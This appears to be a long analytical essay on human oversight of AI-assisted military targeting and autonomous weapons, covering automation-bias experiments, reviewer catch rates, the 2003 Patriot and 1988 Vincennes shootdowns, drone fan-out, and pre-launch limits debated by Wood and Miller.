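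In 2019, while American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. In *Maven's dawn*, an article for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) identifies the occupants as three men on their way home from work at an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody then had to decide whether it was hostile, and the public record doesn't show how they did so.

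### Automation bias

Automation bias, psychologists' term for relying too much on a machine's output, takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person accepts wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a "missile launcher" that is really a crane. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. If a database still lists a clinic as a barracks, no warning appears, so the reviewer assumes the building is safe to attack. Outdated intelligence reportedly contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, calls the underlying habit "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume the machine has already checked the answer.

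People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew overrode it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated drone missions that tested automation bias in 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "ally". One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

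The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, the students reversed their answer 58% of the time and the online participants 67% of the time. In those cases, the students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, and the online group's fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance. Participants had seen pictures of children whom a mistake might kill, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong.

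Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and the robot seemed competent. Nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right, so they couldn't discover that it was guessing. The experiment shows how easily people accept bad advice when they can't check it. A reviewer who has a label, a blurry image and no way of finding out more is in the same position.

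*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. The probability of participants switching their answer after advice from an AI was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% in the middle of the scale, and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge therefore seems to increase reliance on AI, though some of the switching was towards correct advice.

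Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

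The paper suggests that military education may explain the difference. That is plausible, but the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. They also got only 52% of their practice rounds right, about the same as guessing, while the cadets got 77%. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores but can't account for the three-year gap.

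The study also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. That number looks inflated. The study describes these trials as cases where the AI contradicted the participant, but the 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice. Many of the "rejections" were therefore probably cases where cadets had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

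Two other recent experiments suggest that people don't defer to machines more than to other people. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes one that found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. In the other, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then were asked how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After advice to minimise total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answers. Nearly all of them changed their answers again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The cadets seem to have been open to advice from either source, which is still a risk if the adviser is a program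 that gives every reviewer the same mistaken advice.

### Students, volunteers and trained crews

Experiments on students and online volunteers can show that an effect exists and which features of a screen make it stronger or weaker. But they are a poor guide to its size among trained crews, because volunteers have little reason to check carefully. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who earn more by working faster. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did tasks from their own work. Where experts did show the bias on such tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker.

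But expertise doesn't always protect people from being misled by a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The task was very like their daily work, although they knew that no patient depended on the answer.

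Working conditions in a war may make automation bias worse. Crews get tired, and *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that tired participants searching for undersea threats became more confident in their false alarms. Crews also use the same system for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has approved two hundred good targets in a row has learned that checking is a waste of time, and experiments with only ten or twelve trials don't reproduce this effect.

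### A thousand proposed targets

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, the number of wrong strikes is

1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − *c*).

The table shows the results if the reviewer also approves all 900 correct targets. The catch rates are those of the radiologists and the cadets, because no army has published its own.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong strikes | Wrong strikes as a share of all strikes |
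|---|---|---|
| 0% (approves everything) | 100 | 10.0% |
| 20% (least experienced radiologists) | 80 | 8.2% |
| 46% (most experienced radiologists) | 54 | 5.7% |
| 92% (West Point cadets) | 8 | 0.9% |

The last row probably overestimates how many errors a reviewer would catch. It includes every cadet who did not switch to the wrong answer, even those who were wrong from the start. Cadets also studied the aircraft before receiving advice, whereas a reviewer usually starts from the software's proposal. The radiologists' position seems closer to a reviewer's, and by their figures human approval leaves more than half of the errors uncorrected.

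The number of wrong strikes depends on how many targets the software proposes as well as on the catch rate. CSIS estimates that Maven helped to increase the number of targets US forces could strike in a day by a factor of ten. If the software proposes ten times as many targets and the error and catch rates stay the same, there will be ten times as many wrong strikes. To keep the number of wrong strikes constant, the software would have to make a tenth as many errors per target, or the reviewers would have to miss a tenth as large a share of them.

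Checking each target properly would not take many people. One reviewer spending 20 seconds on each target gets through 1,000 in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, the same list takes 167 hours, which perhaps twenty people working eight-hour shifts could finish in a day. Ten minutes may not be enough for a difficult target, but an air force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can find twenty more reviewers, so if reviews are rushed, it is mostly because someone has decided to rush them.

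### Making the check work

The simplest remedy is to slow people down. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the AI's recommendation, or showing it only if they ask. Such measures have reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, supports the same idea. In targeting, reviewers could see the image without its label and identify the object themselves. A delay alone does less, since reviewers can spend it waiting instead of checking, and it could let a mobile radar escape. Judging first is not a complete solution either. Holbrook's participants gave their own answer before seeing the robot's, and most still gave way when the two differed, so reviewers need better evidence as well as more time.

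A second reviewer helps if the two work independently. If each catches 46% of the errors, adding the second reduces the wrong strikes in the example from 54 to 29. If the second reviewer knows that the first has approved the target, or both rely on the same outdated file, the second review may add almost nothing. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a case without any AI. During a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same position. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two American Rangers were wounded. Another reviewer who saw the same reports would probably not have helped. A second reviewer with a different source, such as recent imagery or a list of schools and hospitals, is more likely to catch an error that the first could not see.

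Evidence is mixed on whether displaying the software's uncertainty helps. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the label, so the label made cadets more likely to follow the advice without making them more accurate. A confidence figure helps only if targets marked "90%" turn out to be correct about 90% of the time in the current war, and confirming that requires the checks after strikes that Lewis says are missing. General warnings do even less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who classified patterns with a faulty AI got 35% of the misleading cases wrong, or 32% if they had been warned, while people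 without AI got 4% wrong.

Planted test cases look more promising. Airport scanners occasionally show security staff fake weapons so that supervisors can see who is paying attention. A targeting system could include proposals that its managers know to be wrong, with a safeguard to keep any that are approved from reaching a weapon. Some should test for errors of omission, such as a hospital that the software has failed to flag. If a team caught 20 of 50 planted errors, its catch rate would be about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. This would be an estimate at best, because the fakes would have to resemble real mistakes and reviewers might learn to spot them. None of the experiments above tried this with military crews. But planted tests would replace the borrowed figures in the table with figures measured on the team itself, and a commander who knew that reviewers were missing 60% of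 the errors would have grounds to approve fewer targets a day.

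## Supervising fast or numerous weapons with a power to stop them

A person on the loop controls a weapon by veto: it attacks unless they stop it. If they are confused or looking at another screen, the weapon still fires, whereas a weapon that needs approval for each attack would wait. The supervisor has to notice a mistake, understand it and act before the weapon fires, which is hard when the target is very fast or there are many weapons to watch.

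### Seconds to decide

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a wave-skimming missile 20 kilometres away, roughly where it comes over the horizon. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives after 20,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 67 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it arrives after about 22 seconds.

The crew can't use all of that time. Assume that the ship's system needs five seconds to confirm the detection and classify the object, and that its interceptor flies at 1,000 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship. These round numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

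| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the ship after | 67 s | 22 s |
| Missile is 2 km away after | 60 s | 20 s |
| Interceptor must launch within | 58 s | 18 s |
| Time left for a person after classification | 53 s | 13 s |
| Time left if the crew wants a second shot in reserve | 44 s | none |

The last row allows five seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed. Against the faster missile, the ship would have to fire that interceptor before it finished classifying the target.

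A trained officer with 53 seconds could compare the track with the flight schedule and perhaps ask another ship's crew what they see. Someone already looking at the right screen might recognise an obvious mistake and press a button within 13 seconds, but would have no time to investigate. The crew therefore exercises most of its control over such a weapon earlier, when it decides whether to switch the weapon to automatic and which speeds and directions count as a threat.

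*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. Given the table, that exemption is hard to avoid. But five seconds is very little time for the weapons the rule would still cover. In 2003, an American missile crew had about a minute and still shot down a friendly aircraft.

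### How many robots one person can supervise

Supervisors have limited attention as well as limited time. As a fleet grows, operators have to keep switching between individual drones and the whole mission, which can increase their workload and make them less aware of what is happening, according to *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets.

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot can work alone and how much attention it needs. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the formula as

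fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

Neglect time is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the person needs to restore its performance. The "+ 1" counts the robot the person is attending to while the others work alone.

Suppose a drone searches for 20 minutes before it finds something that a person should look at, and looking takes two minutes. The fan-out is 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11 drones. This assumes that two drones never need help at once and that the person always notices immediately. Cummings and Mitchell correct for this by adding the time that robots spend waiting:

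fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

A robot that needs attention may wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed. If these waits average two minutes, the fan-out in the example falls from 11 to 20 ÷ (2 + 2) + 1 = 6, which is still meant as an upper limit.

Fan-out also depends on how carefully the person checks each target. If it takes ten minutes to judge whether a target is lawful, the fan-out is 3 before accounting for waiting time. An army could therefore raise its fan-out by building better drones or by checking targets less thoroughly.

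So far, teams of armed drones have been small. In a test in Wales, eight drones found and tracked targets together and a person gave the order to strike, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) reported in May. In Ukraine, software from the company Swarmer has coordinated drones on more than a hundred missions, usually three to eight at a time, according to The Decoder. The operator picks the area and authorises the attack. Defense One (2025) reported that the software cut the crew for a mission from nine people to three, but that is still fewer than three drones per person. RUSI, a British defence think tank, says in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that nobody has used true swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones still need one pilot each, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $1,200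 drone is getting an upgrade*.

Sudden changes in the size of a group can themselves cause problems for a supervisor. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked them to name the colour of the one that vanished. When the number of drones changed by two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy showed no clear pattern. When it rose by eight, accuracy was lower than when it stayed the same. The participants were online volunteers doing an artificial task, and software could easily report a missing drone. But an attacker who sends a second wave would cause the same kind of jump in the number of targets, and the supervisor may perform worst at that moment.

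The largest field test so far looks much more encouraging. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. At an exercise in Kentucky in November 2021, one commander in a virtual-reality headset directed about a hundred small ground and air robots, some of them simulated, through a mock town. The commander gave groups orders such as "survey this building", and software chose which robots to send. Sensors on the commander's body measured heart rate, breathing and other signs of strain. Of 12,181 estimates of the commander's workload, 3.2% were above the threshold for overload.

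Only two people served as commander, and both had been on the project since 2017. The robots recognised "hostiles" by reading printed tags, so nobody had to decide whether a real person was a fighter. The details also suggest that the number of robots wasn't the main cause of overload. The longest period of overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came when the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to direct only 30 simulated robots. Later in the same shift, the commander had more than a hundred simulated robots at work and a mostly normal workload. The other commander felt "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose robots and a mistake might have launched real drones beside the safety crew. One person can apparently supervise a hundred robots while everything works, but the power to stop them is most necessary when the equipment or software is failing.

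Cummings and Mitchell tested a veto with twelve people, most of them military personnel or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person used one of four versions of the software, so only three people tried each version. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the supervisor objected within 30 seconds. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% with this version and by up to 67% with the others. Drones waited mainly because people hadn't noticed they needed attention, which accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. A version that recommended schedule changes made matters worse in the harder sessions because people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule.

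The experiment measured delays, not whether people vetoed the right attacks, but it suggests why a veto is risky with many weapons. A supervisor who hasn't noticed a drone delays its attack if the drone needs approval, but lets it go ahead if the drone needs only the absence of a veto. If the supervisor in the earlier example, who can check 11 drones, had 22, about half of the attacks would wait under a rule of approval but go ahead unchecked under a veto.

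According to an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, a soldier who approves every strike by five drones is clearly in control, but one who does so for 50 or 100 has only a symbolic role. This is roughly right when all the drones attack at once, but the number of decisions the soldier faces each hour is the better measure. The soldier has plenty of time to check each target if a hundred drones together find one an hour, but may not if even five are flying over a crowded battlefield.

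### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failure of supervision involves the Patriot, an American air-defence system with an "auto-fire" mode and a semi-automatic mode. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, wrote in a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS that even the semi-automatic mode was slightly more automated than the weapons the Patriot replaced.

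Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at it. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It fired and hit the Tornado, killing the pilot and navigator.

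*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were meant to cover missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado should have identified itself as friendly when challenged electronically, but its transponder had a fault, probably in the power supply, and the cockpit may not have shown it. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit and couldn't see the wider airspace.

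A person decided to launch, and the crew followed its rules of engagement. But nearly everything the crew knew came from the system that had misclassified the Tornado. The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the Patriot, but not to spot false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

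The American military gave a narrower account of the same event. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators blamed the transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". They found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriots had misidentified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns and found that the system's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. Such attacks never came, and in 30 days Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

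An error that is very rare across all flights can be common among the cases where a weapon fires. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But Patriot engaged only nine missiles and two aircraft, so those shootdowns were 18% of its engagements, the friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported. A crew that saw a hostile symbol should have considered how many friendly aircraft were in the sky, but its training made this less likely. Patriot officers had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

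The crews also had reasons to fire. An Iraqi ballistic missile could arrive within three to seven minutes of launch. Slides from an MIT course (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2004) estimate that failing to fire at a real missile could lead to thousands of deaths, while firing at a friendly aircraft would lead to fewer than ten. The Patriots stopped at least eight of the nine missiles, and possibly all of them. The Defense Science Board still recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Without those changes, the power to veto a shot would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the crew saw no reason to use it.

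### The *Vincennes*

Giving people more control doesn't always help. On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded it climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and one linked it to a military code. The captain had less than four minutes to decide after hearing of a possible threat, and he ordered the launch.

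The Navy's investigation found that the combat system had worked as designed, and that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to match that expectation. The display design also made altitude harder to check, because the ship's large screens did not show it and the crew had to compare readings on a smaller one.

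The Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if they had doubted their system's wrong classification, and the *Vincennes* crew might have spared the airliner if they had believed their system's correct readings. Neither case shows that people or machines are generally safer. Both crews needed a quick, independent way to test what they believed, such as a working link to someone with a better view of the airspace.

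### The argument from speed

Armed forces know about these failures, but many officers and analysts think they will have to rely less on human approval anyway. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Enemies will automate their weapons.
2. A weapon that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't.
3. The slower force loses.
4. Armed forces must therefore give up human approval.

The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 comes closest to an official statement of the argument. It warns that fast wars may require fully autonomous systems. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it gives "our adversaries' own advances in AI" as a second reason and predicts that AI will shorten the time from detecting a target to firing at it. It also warns against relying on AI without human oversight, and an appendix says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking".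 Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

The Pentagon says that people stay in charge and that its AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". This is consistent with the doctrine, which describes what the military may need later, but it isn't a promise about the future. Just Security describes weapons that only policy keeps semi-autonomous. For these weapons, a change of policy would be enough to remove the need for human approval.

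Good evidence shows that enemies are automating, at least in the steps before someone decides to fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that Russia and Ukraine already use software that selects targets and directs forces, and urges the American military to catch up. The United States is trying to. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a December 2026 memo set deadlines for establishing the command. But the Ukrainian and British drone teams described above still had a person authorise attacks. The premise is also somewhat circular, since each country's preparations give its rivals a reason to automate further.

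Approval often accounts for little of the time an attack takes. Suppose an army needs 30 minutes to find and identify a mobile radar and assign a weapon to it, then two minutes to approve the strike. Dropping approval would save about 6% of the total. If software cuts the first 30 minutes to one, the same two-minute check takes up two-thirds of the time and begins to look like the obstacle. Speeding up the other steps therefore increases the pressure to drop approval.

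The claim that the slower force loses is true of a ship with 13 seconds to stop a missile, but it is much weaker as a general rule about war. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day, and their commander said people made every final decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have done better by waiting. Speed helps only if the weapon is usually right, and that condition is missing from the argument. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the Pentagon partly because the company insisted that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

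Even if all three premises hold, they justify dropping approval only where there is no time for it. An army with too few people can have each operator supervise several drones and still require approval for every attack. A commentary published by RUSI recommends this for NATO, whose members may not have enough trained people to provide one operator per drone. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for engineering and operating complex systems, proposes a similar design, in which the aircraft handle navigation and coordination while people set the aims and limits, deal with exceptions and authorise actions.

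### From missiles to people

Much of the case for removing people from the decision to fire comes from missile defence, where it is strongest. A ballistic missile has a distinctive speed and path, and it can't surrender or turn out to be a civilian. The defender doesn't choose when the missile arrives. If the defensive weapon fires by mistake into an empty sky, it wastes an interceptor.

Attacks on people usually differ in all of these respects. A fighter and a civilian can look alike, and a fighter who drops his gun may become unlawful to attack within a second. The attacker can often wait, follow the target or come back the next day. The two errors also have different consequences. A missile that a crew fails to stop may destroy a city block, while a drone that fails to attack one suspected fighter usually just misses an opportunity, and one that attacks the wrong person kills someone who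 should not have died. Experts quoted by ABC17 News say that machines aren't ready to weigh how much civilian harm is acceptable and that armed forces should never leave this judgment to them.

Soldiers under attack from a swarm of drones, however, may have as little time as a ship's crew, and shooting at the drones raises few of these problems. Shooting at the people who launched them is a different decision, and there may be more time to make it. Missile defence, in turn, is the easy case only when few friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby, as the Patriot shows.

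### Two fast systems

The argument from speed is about beating the enemy's automation, and it barely covers what happens when two automated systems react to each other. Suppose a drone strays over a border and an automatic battery shoots it down. The drone owner's automated system treats the launch as an attack and strikes the battery, and a third system responds to that strike. All three systems could follow their instructions correctly, and within a minute two governments could be fighting a battle that neither had ordered.

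There is no well-documented case of autonomous weapons starting a battle in this way, so nobody knows how likely it is. But forces can misread each other's weapons even when they are on the same side. In 2003, besides the two Patriot shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Nobody was hurt, and the pilot and the battery's crew had a shared command, which enemies lack, that could sort out the mistake.

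Financial markets offer a closer parallel. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. The fall stopped after an exchange automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Trading firms accept such pauses because they all use the same exchange. No one can halt both sides in a war, so each army would have to build a delay into its own weapons and trust the enemy not to use that delay to fire first.

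## Setting limits before the weapon is released

A delay built into a weapon works even if nobody is watching. People can also set other limits before launch, and once the weapon can't be recalled, these limits are the only control they have. They can set the type of target, the area and length of the search, the number of attacks, and the conditions under which the weapon switches itself off. Wood uses Sean Welsh's terms for this. A weapon carries out its rules in the "firing loop" and people write those rules in the "policy loop", so someone outside the firing loop can still be inside the policy loop.

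### What each limit can and can't prevent

Suppose an army wants to destroy enemy tanks in a farming valley with a munition it can't call back. Wood describes a suitable weapon, which recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but perhaps not from a bulldozer.

Limiting the target type to tanks rules out cars, houses and people on foot, but the weapon could still attack a heavy harvester, or a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. The user can tighten the target profile by requiring several sensors to agree, or by loading a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must never attack. But a stricter profile also prevents attacks on some real targets. A tank on soft ground causes little vibration, so a user who wants to hit it may have to switch off the vibration sensor and lose that check.

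An area limit keeps the munition away from the building site at the end of the valley, but it can't stop a farmer from driving into the search area. The limit also depends on navigation, because a munition that has miscalculated its position could search the wrong valley. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops. Some Russian drones navigate by comparing the camera picture with stored photographs of the ground, but Fakti.bg's *Flash* notes that nobody has published how accurate this is in cloud or after the terrain has changed.

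If the munition searches only between 2:00 and 2:30 a.m., most farmers will be in bed and the tanks will probably still be there, but the time limit will not protect a family fleeing by tractor that night.

A munition with one warhead can make at most one wrong attack, and Wood points out that a weapon carrying a single grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building. But limiting the payload doesn't make that attack more likely to hit the right target, such as a tank, and an army can still launch many munitions.

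The munition could also deactivate itself when its time limit expires or it can no longer determine its position. Unless the mechanism fails, this avoids the problem of the forgotten anti-tank mine. But the safeguard covers only conditions that someone anticipated and the sensors can detect.

The ICRC recommended most of these limits in a 2021 statement, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and the Geneva experts' text lists similar ones. The ICRC would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, limit the duration, area and scale of use, and keep the weapons away from civilians. It also wanted people to supervise the weapons and be able to deactivate them in time, so it did not regard advance limits as a substitute for supervision.

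### Counting wrongful engagements

How much these limits achieve depends on how often the weapon mistakes a civilian object for a target. Suppose the search area covers 10 square kilometres, each square kilometre contains 5 civilian vehicles, and the munition wrongly matches 2% of civilian vehicles to its tank profile. If it can attack every match, the expected number of wrongful engagements is

10 × 5 × 0.02 = 1.

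With a tenth of the area, the number is 1 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.1.

These are averages over many missions. On a single mission over the larger area, there is no wrongful engagement only if all 50 vehicles avoid a false match, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The table also includes a longer search, during which 20 more civilian vehicles arrive each hour, and a search in fog, which raises the false-match rate to 10%.

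| Search | Civilian vehicles | False-match rate | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km², brief | 50 | 2% | 1.0 | 64% |
| 1 km², brief | 5 | 2% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 km², three hours | 110 | 2% | 2.2 | 89% |
| 10 km², brief, in fog | 50 | 10% | 5.0 | over 99% |

The benefit of a smaller area disappears if the army sends ten munitions to search one square kilometre each, since together they would still make one wrongful engagement on average. A small area helps if the army has good reason to believe that it contains the tanks and few civilians.

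The expected number of wrongful engagements is the same whether or not the valley contains any tanks. If it contains five and the munition recognises 90% of them, the munition makes an average of 4.5 correct engagements for every wrongful one, so about 18% of its engagements are wrongful. If the tanks left an hour before launch, all of its engagements are wrongful.

### Why the error rate changes in war

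A false-match rate of 2% describes how the software performed in a particular test. Fog, smoke and cloud make it harder for a camera to classify an object. Image recognition can also fail for reasons no person would anticipate. In an article that Rešlová reprints, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn cites a study in which changing a single pixel led machine-vision systems to a radically different conclusion.

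People also try to fool the software. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, petrol stations have put plastic sheeting around their gas tanks to confuse the cameras on Russian drones, according to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*. An army could also put up dummy tanks to attract attacks. Attacking a dummy in an empty field wastes a munition, but attacking one beside a farmhouse could kill the family living there. An error rate that the makers measured on undisguised vehicles would not include mistakes caused by either kind of deception.

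Unfamiliar surroundings cause errors in clusters. If a certain model of tractor was missing from the software's training data and the software misclassifies it as a tank, it may make no mistakes in one valley and thirty in the next, where every farmer owns one. The average error rate could still be 2%. Launching more munitions with the same software would repeat the error.

### Wood's case for off-the-loop weapons and Miller's against

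Wood argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon even when it is completely beyond their reach. He imagines a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends an autonomous weapon to do it. Wood says the weapon extends the soldier's will, because the soldier set out to destroy whatever armoured vehicles were there. If the soldier knows that the weapon can confuse tanks with bulldozers and sends it at night to reduce the risk, but it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood thinks the soldier was still in control. He compares the soldier to someone who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside.

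On this view, people control the processes they set in motion but never all of the outcomes. Wood still requires users to know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to narrow the possible outcomes. He also thinks planning such an attack makes people consider bystanders in advance.

Seumas Miller (2025), another philosopher, would prohibit off-the-loop weapons and allow some on-the-loop ones. He agrees with Wood that control comes in degrees, and he may accept a somewhat unpredictable weapon if its range is short, its payload is small and civilians have long since left the area. But he doesn't think a program can replace human judgement during the fighting, because war lacks the fixed board and exact rules of chess. What counts as proportionate depends on what is at stake in a particular battle. Miller also finds it very hard to see why anyone would design a weapon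 without an override when they could include one.

Miller describes three situations in which an on-the-loop weapon might be acceptable. In the easiest case, people have enough time and information to judge each attack. When a large number of enemy aircraft attack at once, he requires only that someone can stop the whole engagement. In the hardest case, someone can override the weapon, but a single attacker is approaching too fast for anyone to make an informed decision. Miller considers this an acute dilemma, but thinks using the weapon could be justified if the attacker would otherwise kill a huge number of civilians.

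That last situation weakens his case for a ban. If nobody has time to make an informed decision about using the override, the weapon is effectively off the loop, and only the emergency and the limits set in advance can justify using the weapon. Jamming also gives armies a reason to build weapons without an override, since an override needs a radio link. Still, a supervisor with a working link can act on information that arrives after launch, and Wood's limits don't replace that ability.

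#### If the battlefield changes

Suppose refugees drive into D-14 after the launch. Wood could say that the soldier took a known risk and kept it small. This is convincing for a ten-minute search but much less so for a three-hour one, because the soldier's information is out of date for most of that time. Wood himself says that more time and distance between release and impact require more extensive precautions.

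Miller's supervisor could see the refugees and stop the weapon, as long as the communications link works. If the enemy jams the link, the weapon becomes one that Miller would ban, unless its designers made it stop attacking whenever it loses contact. That safeguard would satisfy both philosophers, but it would let the enemy disable the weapon by jamming the link.

#### If a soldier surrenders

Limits on area and duration do not protect a soldier who has put down his rifle and raised his hands. Developers typically train these systems to recognise broad categories such as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A surrendering soldier still matches the profile for "person". The ICRC's proposal not to use autonomous weapons against people would avoid most such cases, though crews also surrender in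 their vehicles.

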